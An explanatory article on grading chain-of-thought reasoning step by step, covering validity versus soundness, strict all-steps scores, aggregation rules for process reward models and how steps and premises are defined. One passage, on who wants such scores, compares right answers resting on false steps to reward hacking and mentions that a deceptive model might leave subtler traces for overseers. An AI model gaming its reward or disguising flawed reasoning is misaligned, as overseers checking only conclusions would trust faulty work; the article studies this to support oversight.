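# Step-by-step validity scoring of chain-of-thought reasoning: when an explanation counts as correct only if every step follows

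## What is being scored, and why is a right answer not enough?

Step-by-step validity scoring is a way of grading the reasoning that a language model writes out on its way to an answer. A judge checks whether each step follows from the question and the steps before it. The reasoning passes only if every step does, so one invalid step fails the whole of it, even when the final answer is right. The judge may be a person, a second language model or a logic solver (a program that checks inferences written in a formal language).

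The written reasoning is usually called a chain of thought, or chain for short. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, defined it as a series of intermediate reasoning steps, in ordinary language, that lead to the final output. In their opening example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The steps are that he started with 5, that 2 cans of 3 make 6, and that 5 + 6 = 11. When they put a few worked examples like this before a new question, large enough models wrote out their own steps and got more questions right.

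Those chains were a few sentences long. Developers have since trained models with reinforcement learning that rewards chains ending in correct answers, and chains have grown longer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) counted each block of text between blank lines as a step and got hundreds of steps per answer, sometimes more than a thousand, from a fairly small model. The reinforcement learning reward depends on the final answer, so a chain that reaches the correct answer despite a bad step in the middle gets the same reward as one with no bad steps.

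### A right answer by wrong steps

*Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ling, Fang and colleagues, 2023) includes a real example from GSM8K, a widely used set of school-level word problems. The problem asks for the difference, as a percentage, between the chance that Jerry rolls higher than 3 on a six-sided die and the chance that he rolls two even numbers in a row. Three of the six faces are greater than 3, so the first chance is 50%. The second is 50% × 50%, or 25%. The difference is 25%, which is the answer in the key.

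GPT-3.5 also answered 25%. Its chain, slightly shortened, went like this:

1. Two of the six outcomes are greater than 3, so the probability is 2/6, or 1/3.
2. Two even numbers in a row can come up in three ways (2-4, 4-6, 6-2) out of 36, so the probability is 3/36, or 1/12.
3. 1/3 − 1/12 = 1/4, so the first event is 25% more likely.

The first step miscounts, since 4, 5 and 6 are all greater than 3. The second omits six of the nine even pairs, including 2-2 and 4-2. But both probabilities are too low by exactly 1/6, so the subtraction in the third step cancels the errors, and a grader who checks only the final answer would mark the solution correct.

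Models sometimes reach a right answer through faulty reasoning. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains in which LaMDA, a Google model of the time, had reached the right answer to a GSM8K problem, and found two that had done so by coincidence. A more recent count, in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), is higher. It covers 237 solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard test questions, with one solution per question from each of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 solutions with a correct final answer, 24, or about one in six, contained a false step.

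Those two numbers don't show a trend, because the problems, models and readers all differ. The physics figure is also somewhat uncertain, because the lead author had to settle the label in 16 of the 24 cases. And Yeadon and colleagues were looking for false claims, which is similar to looking for steps that don't follow, but not the same. Still, the two counts suggest that a right answer is decent evidence of good steps on school arithmetic and weaker evidence on hard physics, where a model may have memorised the problem, made a lucky guess or made errors that cancel.

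A wrong answer is more informative about the steps than a right one. Ling and colleagues observed that whenever a model's final answer was wrong, at least one of its steps contained a mistake, but the answer alone doesn't show which step.

### Entailment, validity and soundness

A conclusion follows from its premises, or is entailed by them, if it cannot be false while they are true. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true.

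An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, even if every sentence in it is false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives this example: all toasters are made of gold, all things made of gold are time-travel devices, therefore all toasters are time-travel devices. The argument is valid because the conclusion would have to be true if the premises were, but it is unsound because the premises are false. The same entry also gives an invalid argument in which every sentence was true during John Paul II's papacy: every pope lives at the Vatican, John Paul II lives at the Vatican, therefore John Paul II is a pope. The conclusion doesn't follow, because a Swiss Guard could also live there.

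The word "cannot" in the definition makes deductive validity the standard for validity scoring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* calls an argument deductively valid when its premises, if true, guarantee its conclusion. Plenty of good everyday reasoning falls short of this standard because it only makes its conclusion likely. For example, a shop has opened at nine every morning this year, so it will open at nine tomorrow. The entry calls such arguments inductively valid.

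Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, carried these distinctions over to language models. They built a dataset called REVEAL, in which human annotators labelled the individual steps of about a thousand chains. Their instructions include a small example. The question is whether California or Texas has the bigger population, and the chain reads:

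1. The population of Texas is 39.53 million.
2. The population of California is 39.24 million.
3. Thus, Texas has a bigger population than California.
4. So the answer is Texas.

Step 3 counts as logically correct because Texas would be the more populous state if the two population figures were right. In fact, Texas has far fewer than 39.53 million people, and California is more populous. Annotators who judged the logic had to assume that every outside fact in the chain was true. In a separate task, annotators compared those facts with Wikipedia paragraphs.

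This is nearly the reverse of the die problem, where the steps were bad but the answer was right. Here the comparison is valid, but the answer is wrong. The Texas chain needs a better source for its figures, whereas the dice chain needs better reasoning, because the question supplied all the necessary facts and the model's counts didn't follow from them.

### True, valid, relevant, relied on

A step can be true, valid, relevant to the question, and something the model actually relied on. It can have some of these properties without the others more easily than one might expect.

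A reasoning step is valid if it follows from its premises, whether or not it is true of the world. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, a survey of the field, use the example "Albert Einstein died in 1965". Einstein died in 1955, so the step is false. If the question gives the year as 1955, the step is also what they call ungrounded, meaning that the supplied material doesn't support it. If earlier steps have established that he was born in 1879 and died at 76, the step is invalid, since those numbers add up to 1955. But if an earlier step had wrongly put his age at death at 86, the same step would be valid, though still false.

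A step is relevant if it helps answer the question. Jacovi and colleagues label relevance separately, and under their scheme an irrelevant step does not invalidate the chain. Lee and Hockenmaier likewise separate validity from what they call utility, a step's contribution to reaching the correct answer. A model could therefore restate the question five times before starting to solve it without lowering its validity score, since a statement always follows from itself. Anyone who wants chains to be short or to the point has to measure that separately.

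Whether the model relied on a step is a different question, because it is about the model's behaviour and can't be answered from the text alone. Du and colleagues compare two similar remarks from one long solution to a competition geometry problem. In the first, the model writes that it may have made an error in the problem setup and should check again. Some way further on, it writes that the error may be in the coordinates of point A. The researchers had the model finish the solution many times from successive points in the chain and counted how often it reached its original final answer. The first remark made no difference, while the second, which uncovered a sign error, raised the probability of reaching that answer from about 52% to about 94%.

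*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) calls a step that has a causal effect on the model's answer a true-thinking step, and one that has almost none a decorative-thinking step. It tests for this effect by slightly altering the numbers in the reasoning and checking what happens to the answer. A decorative step may still be valid, and an invalid step may have determined the answer. In the die problem, we can't tell from the text whether GPT-3.5 got 25% by doing that subtraction or would have written 25% anyway.

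### Two meanings of "faithful"

Much of the confusion in this field comes from the word "faithful", which researchers use in two senses. A chain can be faithful in one sense but not the other.

Lee and Hockenmaier found that "faithfulness" more commonly means logical consistency between what the model writes and the question or the earlier steps. Validity scoring concerns this kind of faithfulness. The other kind is causal faithfulness, which means that the chain reflects the computation that produced the answer.

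*Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (Creswell and Shanahan, 2022) deliberately joins faithfulness and validity. It calls a system faithful when its underlying computations mirror the textbook definition of logical validity, and it presents a system built to meet that definition. One model selects statements from the supplied text, a second model draws an inference from them without seeing the question, and the final answer has to come from the last inference. The written steps therefore produce the answer, because the design leaves no other way to reach it. There is no such guarantee when an ordinary model writes its chain of thought freely.

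*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) defines faithfulness in two ways. Consistency-based faithfulness compares the model's chain with the correct chain. Intervention-based faithfulness tests whether changing an intermediate step changes the later output accordingly. The paper points out that the consistency-based test cannot distinguish real step-by-step reasoning from a justification made up afterwards.

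*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest terminology. It uses "faithfulness" only for whether the chain reflects what the model relied on, and "validity" only for whether the steps are correct, and it notes that a model may rely on wrong reasoning. Not everyone uses the terms this way, so a reader who sees a "faithfulness score" should check whether the judge compared the chain with its premises or with the model's behaviour.

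### Who wants such a score

The clearest case is a user who doesn't know the answer to their question. Creswell and Shanahan object that such a user can't verify a bare answer, whereas a visible chain lets them spot mistakes and judge whether the conclusion is justified. Someone who didn't know that the answer to the die problem was 25% could still see that three faces of a die are greater than 3. Ling and colleagues go further by proposing that a system sample several chains and reply "unknown" if none is rigorous. They say explicitly that their aim is not simply to maximise the number of correct answers.

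Another complaint, from researchers who compare models, is that accuracy alone doesn't show how a model got its answers. Nwadike and colleagues point out that a model may have seen the test questions in training, or may be exploiting a pattern in how the test was put together, and that its accuracy will look the same as if it had worked the problems out. The answer keys also contain errors. Yeadon and colleagues closely checked 99 of the physics questions and found 16 whose official answer was incorrect or physically impossible, so a model that reasoned properly on one of those would have lost the point.

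Step scores can also show where models fail. On *PhysElite* (2026), a set of olympiad-level physics problems, the best model got 33.7% of the final answers right, and every model's average step score was higher than its answer accuracy. Models often got the early part of a derivation right and went wrong later. That is useful to someone trying to improve a model, but seeing it requires a score with partial credit, because a score that requires every step to be valid would give those derivations zero.

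Step-by-step scoring also matters to people who oversee AI systems whose answers they can't check directly. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI safety body, notes that AI agents may now work on their own in places such as critical infrastructure and financial services, and puts mistakes first among the things an overseer may need to detect. Such work often has no answer key. Nwadike and colleagues add that when a model uses tools, one incorrect intermediate step can cause damage later even if the final answer happens to be correct.

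Yeadon and colleagues chose their physics problems with overseers in mind. They compare a right answer resting on a false step to reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way its designers didn't intend. In both cases the output looks fine but the process behind it is flawed, so an overseer who checks only conclusions will accept it. The comparison is limited because the errors in the physics solutions were ordinary mistakes, and a model trying to deceive a reader might leave much less obvious signs.

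## How is the all-steps-must-hold score defined and computed?

Ling and colleagues define the strict, all-or-nothing score formally. A step sᵢ has validity V(sᵢ) = 1 if it can be deduced from its premises, meaning the question, the rest of the context and all the earlier steps. Otherwise V(sᵢ) = 0. For a chain S of m steps,

V(S) = V(s₁) ∧ V(s₂) ∧ … ∧ V(sₘ)

where ∧ means "and". In the die problem, both probability counts are invalid and the final subtraction is valid, so V(S) = 0.

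Creswell and Shanahan take nearly the same condition from textbook logic. They treat a step as a set of statements, called the selection, and one statement inferred from it. A chain is connected if every selected statement either appears in the context or is the conclusion of an earlier step. It is valid if it is connected and each inference follows from its selection. Suppose a step selects "all swans are white", which is neither in the context nor an earlier conclusion, and infers that a particular swan is white. The inference follows from the selection, but the chain isn't connected, so it isn't valid. It also fails under Ling and colleagues' definition, because the supplied premises don't entail the conclusion.

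*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue et al., 2025) calls the condition hard soundness. The paper uses an entailment model, which takes premises and a claim and returns the probability that the premises entail the claim. A chain is hard-sound if every claim in it gets a probability of exactly 1 given everything before it. Despite the name, the condition tests validity, because the paper assumes the supplied premises are true.

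### Matching a reference proof

An older score looks similar but measures something else. *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) introduced EntailmentBank, a set of 1,840 proofs of answers to school science questions. Each proof is a tree with facts at the bottom, intermediate conclusions drawn from groups of facts, and the answer at the top. The paper's definition of a valid tree is another form of the one above, since every statement must follow from those directly beneath it.

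They had no automatic way to check that, so they compared each generated tree with the one an expert had written. A tree scores 1 on their overall "AllCorrect" measure if it uses the same facts, groups them in the same way and has intermediate conclusions that are similar enough, and 0 otherwise.

A valid proof can fail this test. For example, the given facts might be that a nail is made of iron, iron is a metal, and things made of metal conduct electricity. The expert might combine all three in one step to conclude that a nail conducts electricity. A model might first conclude that a nail is made of metal, then use the third fact to reach the same conclusion. Both proofs are valid, but the model's proof gets 0 because its steps don't match the expert's.

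Automatic comparison often marked valid trees as wrong. When Dalvi and colleagues rated 50 generated trees by hand, they judged 58% fully correct, while the rate from automatic comparison was 35.6%. Yang, Deng and Chen (2022), in *Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search*, add that the problem is worst for long proofs, which can be arranged in more ways. A fall in AllCorrect as proofs get longer therefore exaggerates how much worse the models do on long proofs.

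Matching can also be too lenient. An intermediate conclusion counts as correct if an automatic similarity measure scores it as close enough to the expert's sentence. In a check against 300 hand-scored examples, that measure had a specificity of 0.80, so about a fifth of the wrong sentences passed.

Some training labels require more than validity. Creswell and Shanahan trained a model to guide their system's search for proofs, and labelled a step "correct" only if it was valid and lay on the shortest reference proof. That is sensible when the aim is to reach an answer quickly, but using the label to measure validity would mean rejecting valid steps that aren't on that proof.

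### What the earlier steps add

The definition lets a step use earlier steps as premises. For ideal deductive entailment, an explanation passes this test exactly when every step follows from the context alone.

One direction is immediate. If a step follows from the context, adding premises can't stop it from following.

For the other direction, we take the steps in order. The first step has no earlier steps to use, so it follows from the context alone. The second follows from the context plus the first. Whenever the context is true, the first step is true, so the second is true too, which means the second also follows from the context alone. The same argument applies to each later step.

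This is a result about whole chains. A single step can follow from an earlier wrong step without following from the context.

The main reason to include the earlier steps is that they make each step small enough to check. Checking the last line of a long proof against the question alone may be as hard as finding the proof. You et al. give an example from a set of artificial puzzles. The context contains one fact, D8, and a shuffled list of rules such as "D8 leads to U8". Applying five of these rules in order leads from D8 to H3, which the chain derives in its fifth claim. The judge scored this claim 1 when given the earlier claims but 0 when given only the context, although the claim does follow from the context.

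Real chains show a similar effect, but it depends on the judge. You et al. measured error detection by macro-F1, which ranges from 0 to 1. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, supplying the earlier claims raised macro-F1 from 0.48 to 0.60 on PRMBench, a set of mathematical solutions, and from 0.59 to 0.70 on DeltaBench, which has longer chains. With Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, it lowered macro-F1 on DeltaBench from 0.58 to 0.51.

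The earlier steps also allow separate verdicts inside a flawed chain. In the same puzzle, the seventh claim uses a rule that doesn't exist to derive SG. The eighth applies a real rule to SG. Judged from the context alone, both claims fail. Judged with the earlier claims as premises, only the seventh fails, and that is where the mistake was made. (You and colleagues still want the eighth to count as an error, and their method, ARES, leaves out unsupported claims when it judges later ones.)

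In ideal logic, taken literally, contradictory premises entail every statement. If step 2 contradicts the question, no later step judged from both can be invalid. The chain has already failed, so its verdict doesn't change, but a count of its bad steps would be meaningless. Judging each step only from the premises it uses mostly avoids this problem. Creswell and Shanahan's selections do that, and Ling and colleagues have the model list the smallest set of premises each step needs.

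The equivalence also means that if a maths problem has exactly one answer, a "chain" consisting of only that answer is valid, because the answer follows from the question. Similarly, Lee and Hockenmaier point out that deleting a step from a correct chain leaves the next step valid, because it can still be deduced from the question, even if a reader can no longer tell where its numbers came from. They call this kind of gap incoherence and score it separately. For a validity score to require shown working, it has to limit how much a single step may do.

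### Two rates from the same verdicts

Once a judge has labelled the steps of many chains, two rates can summarise the labels. The step-validity rate is the share of all steps that are valid, and the chain-validity rate is the share of chains with no invalid step.

Suppose a model writes four chains of five steps each, and two of the twenty steps are invalid. The step-validity rate is 18/20, or 90%. If the invalid steps are in different chains, two of the four chains pass, and the chain-validity rate is 50%. If they are in the same chain, three pass, and the rate is 75%.

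With more chains, the gap can be very large. Suppose 100 chains of ten steps contain 100 bad steps, so the step-validity rate is again 90%. If every chain has one bad step, no chain passes, but if the bad steps fill ten chains, the other 90 pass. The chain-validity rate can therefore be anywhere from 0% to 90%, and readers generally can't calculate one rate from the other when a paper reports only one.

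Real data can come close to the unfavourable extreme. *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (Ye, Melo and colleagues, 2025) used human labels for solutions to 150 competition maths problems. Of the 1,152 steps, 129 were labelled wrong, so almost 89% were acceptable. But the labelling stopped at the first error in each solution. If there was one solution per problem, as the step counts suggest, the 129 errors belong to 129 different solutions, and only 21 of the 150 (14%) had no labelled error. These figures are weak evidence of how often the model normally goes wrong, because the researchers who collected the labels deliberately chose mostly solutions with wrong answers.

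### The arithmetic of length

Longer chains are less likely to pass under a strict score. If each step is valid with probability p, independently of the others, a chain of n steps passes with probability pⁿ.

| Valid steps | 5-step chains that pass | 20-step chains | 50-step chains | 200-step chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 90% | 67% | 36% | 2% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% | 82% |

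The last column matters because current models can write hundreds of steps for one answer. For half of its 200-step chains to pass, a model would need about 99.65% of its steps to be valid. A judge's mistakes compound in the same way, so a judge that wrongly fails 2% of good steps will fail about a third of flawless 20-step chains.

Chain length also affects comparisons between models. A model that writes 50 short steps can have a much lower chain-validity rate than one that writes five, even if both have the same error rate per step. The longer chain is more likely to contain an error, but the lower rate doesn't mean that the model is worse at drawing inferences.

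Real errors are not independent, so the table is only a guide. Ling and colleagues describe a snowball effect in which an early mistake tends to cause more, because the model bases each step on the previous ones. Problems also differ in difficulty. If half the problems on a test are easy and have only valid steps, and the other half are hard and have 96% valid steps, the average is 98%. At that average, the table predicts that 36% of 50-step chains pass. But all the easy chains pass, along with 13% of the hard ones, for a total of about 56%. When errors cluster in this way, more chains pass than the average step validity would suggest.

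### Where one step ends and the next begins

All of these counts depend on the method used to split the text into steps. Common methods are to split at each sentence or blank line, or to ask a language model to do it. Lee and Hockenmaier point out that the layout of a chain depends heavily on the model's training examples, so a simple rule may produce large steps from one model and small steps from another.

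The step-validity rate depends on how a chain is divided into steps, even when the reasoning is the same. Suppose a chain has ten sentences, one of them invalid. If each sentence counts as a step, the step-validity rate is 90%. If the chain is divided into two paragraphs of five sentences, the rate is 50%, because one of the two paragraphs contains the invalid sentence. If each sentence is split into two clauses and only one clause is invalid, the rate is 95%.

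One advantage of the strict score is that, with an ideal judge, moving the boundaries between steps wouldn't change the verdict on the whole chain. By the equivalence above, a chain passes exactly when every claim in it follows from the context, and the claims are the same wherever the boundaries fall.

Actual judges are less stable. In *RECEVAL*, Prasad, Saha and colleagues (2023) split the same chains into steps in three ways and measured how well their automatic scores tracked planted errors. For one type of error, which they call swaps, the correlation was 0.38 with sentences as steps, 0.28 with smaller units each containing a single claim, and 0.13 with the entire chain as one step.

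### Scores between 0 and 1

Many judges return a number for each step instead of a yes or no. The most common are process reward models, which are trained to score the steps of a solution. Users must then combine the step scores into a single score for the chain, usually to choose among several solutions to the same problem.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) multiply the step scores in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They interpret each score as the probability that the step is correct, and the product as the probability that every step is correct. This works even if errors aren't independent, as long as each score is the probability that the step is correct given that all earlier steps were. Their training data fits that reading fairly well, since they used labels only up to the first incorrect step.

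The alternatives are to take the lowest step score, the ordinary mean, or the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n scores. Here is what each rule gives for three invented chains:

| Chain | Product | Lowest score | Mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps, all scored 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 20 steps, all scored 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 20 steps, 19 scored 0.99 and one 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

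The product is higher for shorter chains as well as for better ones. The lowest score depends only on the worst step, so a chain with one doubtful step ties with a chain of twenty equally doubtful steps. The mean is high when the steps are generally good, which hides an almost certain error in the third chain. The geometric mean also doesn't depend on length, but one bad step lowers it more than it lowers the ordinary mean.

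If the judge gives each step only 0 or 1, most of these differences disappear. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the product of such scores is 1 only when every step is correct. The lowest score and the geometric mean then equal the product, so all three match the strict rule. The mean becomes the share of valid steps in the chain.

Papers differ in which rule they use. Ye and colleagues define the score of a solution as the product. Prasad and colleagues use the lowest score, on the principle that a chain is only as good as its least correct step. *Free Process Rewards Without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) also uses the lowest score. *TrajSelector* (2025) uses the ordinary mean, and *Grounding the Score* (2026), on reasoning about images, uses the geometric mean.

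The choice between the product and the minimum depends partly on the type of step score. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) multiplies the scores of models trained to classify steps as correct or incorrect, and takes the minimum for models that output arbitrary real numbers. A good reason not to multiply the latter is that they can be negative, as Yuan and colleagues' step scores can, and the product of two negative scores is positive.

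Researchers usually compare the rules by having a model write many solutions to each problem, picking the one with the highest score under each rule, and checking its final answer. The differences in accuracy are often small. Lightman and colleagues chose among 1,860 solutions per problem and got 78.2% of the answers right with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compared the product with the score of the last step alone and found the last step's score marginally better.

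But the rules can pick different chains even when their accuracy is similar. *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) applied the product and the geometric mean to the same step scores from a Qwen process reward model. On 500 GSM8K problems, each rule picked a chain with a correct answer 447 times, but the two rules picked different chains for 121 of the problems. On 500 harder problems, they picked correct answers 372 and 369 times and different chains for 216 of the problems.

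Zheng also deleted one step from a solution, had it rescored, and put it back among the candidates. In all 14 combinations of scoring model and problem set, this changed the winning solution more often under the product than under the geometric mean, by about ten percentage points on average. With the Qwen model the difference was only one or two points, and the statistical tests were inconclusive. We'd expect the product to be more affected because removing a step removes a factor that is usually below 1, so the product goes up unless the other scores fall. A system that selects by product therefore tends somewhat to favour solutions that leave out steps.

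None of these experiments shows which rule best measures validity, because they test how well each rule selects answers. *Grounding the Score*, for example, recommends the geometric mean because it selects well. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) instead adopts the minimum, arguing that a single error invalidates a proof, even though the mean did slightly better in its tests.

### Is the strict score too strict?

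That is also the main argument for the strict score. If only the 31st step of a 50-step proof doesn't follow, everything that depends on that step is unsupported. A user deciding whether to trust the conclusion needs to know about the gap, but an average score of 98% would hide it.

Averages are also easy to inflate. A five-step chain with one bad step has a step-validity rate of 80%. Adding fifteen trivially valid restatements of the question raises the rate to 95%, but the strict verdict is 0 in both cases. *Exploring Generative Process Reward Modeling for Semi-Structured Data* (2025) raises a similar objection to the plain mean, which gives irrelevant steps as much influence as decisive ones. On four sets of questions about tables, giving more weight to the final steps improved answer accuracy by 1.1 to 4.6 percentage points.

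The main objection to such a strict score is that it treats minor and severe errors alike. A chain with a small arithmetic mistake in its 49th step gets 0, and so does a chain that is nonsense from its second step onwards. You et al. make this objection to hard soundness, arguing that it is a precise standard but can't measure how bad the errors are, particularly in long chains. Dalvi et al. sampled 100 steps from proof trees that had scored 0 overall and found that 30 were correct and another 13 nearly so.

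A strict score can also stop being useful for comparing models. Suppose two models write 200-step chains, one with 97% valid steps and the other with 98%. Under the table's assumptions, their pass rates are about 0.2% and 2%. A test with 100 problems probably wouldn't be enough to distinguish them, although the second model makes a third fewer invalid steps.

Some errors don't affect the conclusion. A model may make a mistake in one approach, abandon it and then solve the problem correctly another way. The simple conjunction marks that chain as incorrect. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring the reasoning as a tree. Each conclusion gets the lowest score among its premises and the step that produced it, with supplied facts scored as 1. A bad step therefore lowers the final score only if the answer depends on it. But someone has to work out which steps depend on which, because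 an ordinary chain of thought doesn't include that information.

A compromise is to record where the first error occurs. *Grounding the Score* tests a version that divides the position of the first error by the number of steps, and finds that it generally selects about as well as the geometric mean. Unlike the strict score, it distinguishes a first error at step 2 from one at step 49. However, a 50-step proof whose only error is in its last line would score close to 1, even though its conclusion doesn't follow.

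## When does a step count as following from the earlier ones?

All of these scores depend on judging single steps, and the definition of a valid step leaves a lot to the judge. Two careful judges can disagree about a step because one allows a shortcut, or a fact from general knowledge, that the other doesn't. Since one failed step fails the whole chain, these choices can change the chain-validity rate a lot.

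### Which inferences are allowed, and how large may a step be?

Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, give an unusually explicit classification. They generated questions from small hierarchies of categories, in wording simple enough for a program to translate each sentence of a model's chain into logic and check it. In one example, the context includes the statements that Fae is a cat, cats are carnivores, carnivores are mammals, and carnivores are not herbivorous. The model has to say whether the statement "Fae is not herbivorous" is true. In the reference proof, each fact and each general rule appears before the step that uses it.

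They label each step for validity, size and usefulness:

- A step is strictly valid if it follows by the rules of inference that appear in the reference proofs. Here there is only one, modus ponens, which takes us from "cats are carnivores" and "Fae is a cat" to "Fae is a carnivore". A step is broadly valid if it needs a stronger set of rules. The only extra rule they came across joins two generalisations, as in "cats are carnivores, carnivores are mammals, so cats are mammals". Any other step is invalid.
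- A step is atomic if it takes exactly one application of a rule.
- A step is misleading if it starts from statements in the reference proof but arrives at one that isn't there. They call the other steps "correct", which here means on track and has nothing to do with truth, so "useful" is a clearer word.

| Type of step | Example |
|---|---|
| Strictly valid, atomic, useful | "Fae is a carnivore", once the chain has stated that Fae is a cat and that cats are carnivores |
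| Strictly valid, atomic, misleading | "Fae is a mammal", once the chain has stated that Fae is a carnivore and that carnivores are mammals |
| Strictly valid, non-atomic, useful | "Fae is a carnivore", straight after "Fae is a cat" |
| Strictly valid, non-atomic, misleading | "Fae is a mammal", straight after "Fae is a carnivore" |
| Broadly valid, useful | "Cats are not herbivorous" |
| Broadly valid, misleading | "Cats are mammals" |
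| Invalid | "Carnivores are cats" |

Under the plain definition of entailment, every row except the last passes. Entailment doesn't limit how many inferences a step contains or which rules a reader would use to reach its conclusion. The other distinctions are extra requirements that a judge may impose.

Saparov and He impose them in four combinations, each of which gives a different "proof accuracy". In all four, a proof counts as correct if some path of acceptable steps leads from the premises to the conclusion. Here is how three correct proofs about Fae would fare:

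| Measure | Steps allowed on the path | Full reference proof | Proof that never states "cats are carnivores" | Proof that goes through "cats are not herbivorous" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | strictly valid, atomic and useful | passes | fails | fails |
| "Skip" | the same, plus useful non-atomic steps | passes | passes | fails |
| Broad | the same as strict, plus broadly valid steps | passes | fails | passes |
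| Valid | any strictly or broadly valid step | passes | passes | passes |

Small steps are useful partly because a judge can check one inference more easily than five. A limit on step size also rules out a one-step "chain" that contains only the answer.

But a limit on step size also rejects good reasoning. Saparov and He tested InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, on proofs that needed five inferences about fictional categories. Every worked example in the prompt took one small step at a time, but 2.4% of the model's steps were non-atomic, meaning they skipped smaller steps. Saparov and He compare this to the way people skip steps when reasoning aloud. If such steps occurred independently at that rate, a rule against them would reject about a fifth of ten-step chains, including some without mistakes. Saparov and He favour the most permissive measure because it tracked answer accuracy best.

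The strict label also depends on an arbitrary choice in how the dataset was built. If the program that generated the reference proofs had combined generalisations, "cats are not herbivorous" would have been strictly valid. Strict validity is therefore more useful for checking whether a model imitates a given proof style than for checking whether it reasons well.

People also disagree about what is too obvious to write down. Lee and Hockenmaier mention the statement that a part of something is present in that thing. EntailmentBank's annotators marked it as a necessary step, but it is marked as unnecessary in a later dataset.

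A judge can avoid setting a fixed limit on step size by splitting large steps instead of failing them. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) describes a language-model checker that replaces any step containing several real inferences with smaller steps and judges each one. The size of the original step then affects only how much work the judge has to do. But the judge now supplies part of the reasoning, which may not be what the writer had in mind.

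### Which premises may the judge use?

The definition in the previous section lets a step draw on the question, the rest of the context and all earlier steps. In a long chain, most of that material is irrelevant to the step, so some researchers give the judge only the premises the step needs.

*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) defines the premises Pᵢ of a step sᵢ as a set of earlier steps that meets two conditions. Let F(s | P) be 1 if someone can verify step s from the set P alone, and 0 otherwise.

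- Verifiability: F(sᵢ | Pᵢ) = 1. The set is enough to check the step.
- Minimality: F(sᵢ | Pᵢ without sⱼ) = 0 for every sⱼ in Pᵢ. If we remove any member of the set, we can no longer check the step.

Suppose a chain has established that Ann is older than Bo and that Bo is older than Cy, and the next step says that Ann is older than Cy. Both earlier statements are premises, because the step doesn't follow from either one alone. If the chain has also mentioned that Bo plays the piano, minimality excludes that statement from the premises.

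More than one set of premises can meet the conditions. If a later step in the chain is that Ann isn't the youngest of the three, it follows from "Ann is older than Bo" alone, and also from "Ann is older than Cy" alone, so each statement is a minimal set of premises. If the model chooses one and the reference lists the other, someone comparing the two could mark a correct answer wrong.

An ideal judge would reach the same verdict whether given all the earlier material or only the premises a step needs. A step that follows from some of the earlier material also follows from all of it, and if it follows from all of it, we can discard unneeded statements until we reach a minimal set that still supports the step. The choice of premises matters because judges are fallible and the chosen set may be wrong.

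Judges that can make mistakes generally do better when they see less of the solution. Mukherjee and colleagues had language models find the premises of each step in solutions to maths problems. The models then checked the calculation using the step alone, and the logic using the step and its premises. This raised the accuracy of identifying errors by 6 to 16 percentage points compared with showing the models everything written so far.

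A missing premise can make a valid step look unsupported, whereas an unnecessary one only adds clutter. GPT-4o found between 90% and 94% of the premises on the four sets of problems tested. At 92%, a step with two premises would lose at least one about 15% of the time, if the misses were independent. A judge who then failed every step that seemed unsupported would fail a lot of good chains.

Ling and colleagues avoid the search by having the model cite the premises of each step as it writes. A step can then fail by using information that isn't in the premises it cites, which they call a grounding error. For example, if a step correctly computes the total price of some tickets but cites only the number of tickets and not the price of each, it follows from everything written so far but not from what it cites.

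Failing that step is reasonable if readers will use the citations to check the argument, because a wrong citation sends them to the wrong place. If the aim is to measure whether the model can draw inferences, the missing citation is a clerical error.

### May a step use knowledge that nobody has stated?

Ling and colleagues give a problem that asks how many apples Marin eats in November if he eats 4 a day. The answer is 4 × 30 = 120, but the problem doesn't state that November has 30 days. Under a literal reading of their definition, that step would be invalid because the stated premises don't entail it. They allow it anyway as common knowledge, but would mark a step invalid if it used 29 days for November.

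Jacovi and colleagues treat such facts differently. They sort steps into those that state an outside fact (about 59% of steps in their data), those that draw an inference (about 40%), and those that do both (about 1%). As with the Texas chain, they judge facts and inferences separately, even when one step contains both. They would therefore judge "November has 29 days, so Marin eats 116 apples" to be logically valid but factually wrong.

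| Rule for outside facts | "November has 30 days, so he eats 120" | "November has 29 days, so he eats 116" |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the question and earlier steps | invalid | invalid |
| Allow common knowledge | valid | invalid |
| Judge facts separately | valid, with a true fact | valid, with a false fact |

The first rule is the easiest to apply consistently, but almost no everyday question contains all the facts needed to answer it. Allowing common knowledge is closer to how people read an explanation, but the judge then has to decide what counts as common, which is easy for the length of November and harder for the boiling point of ethanol.

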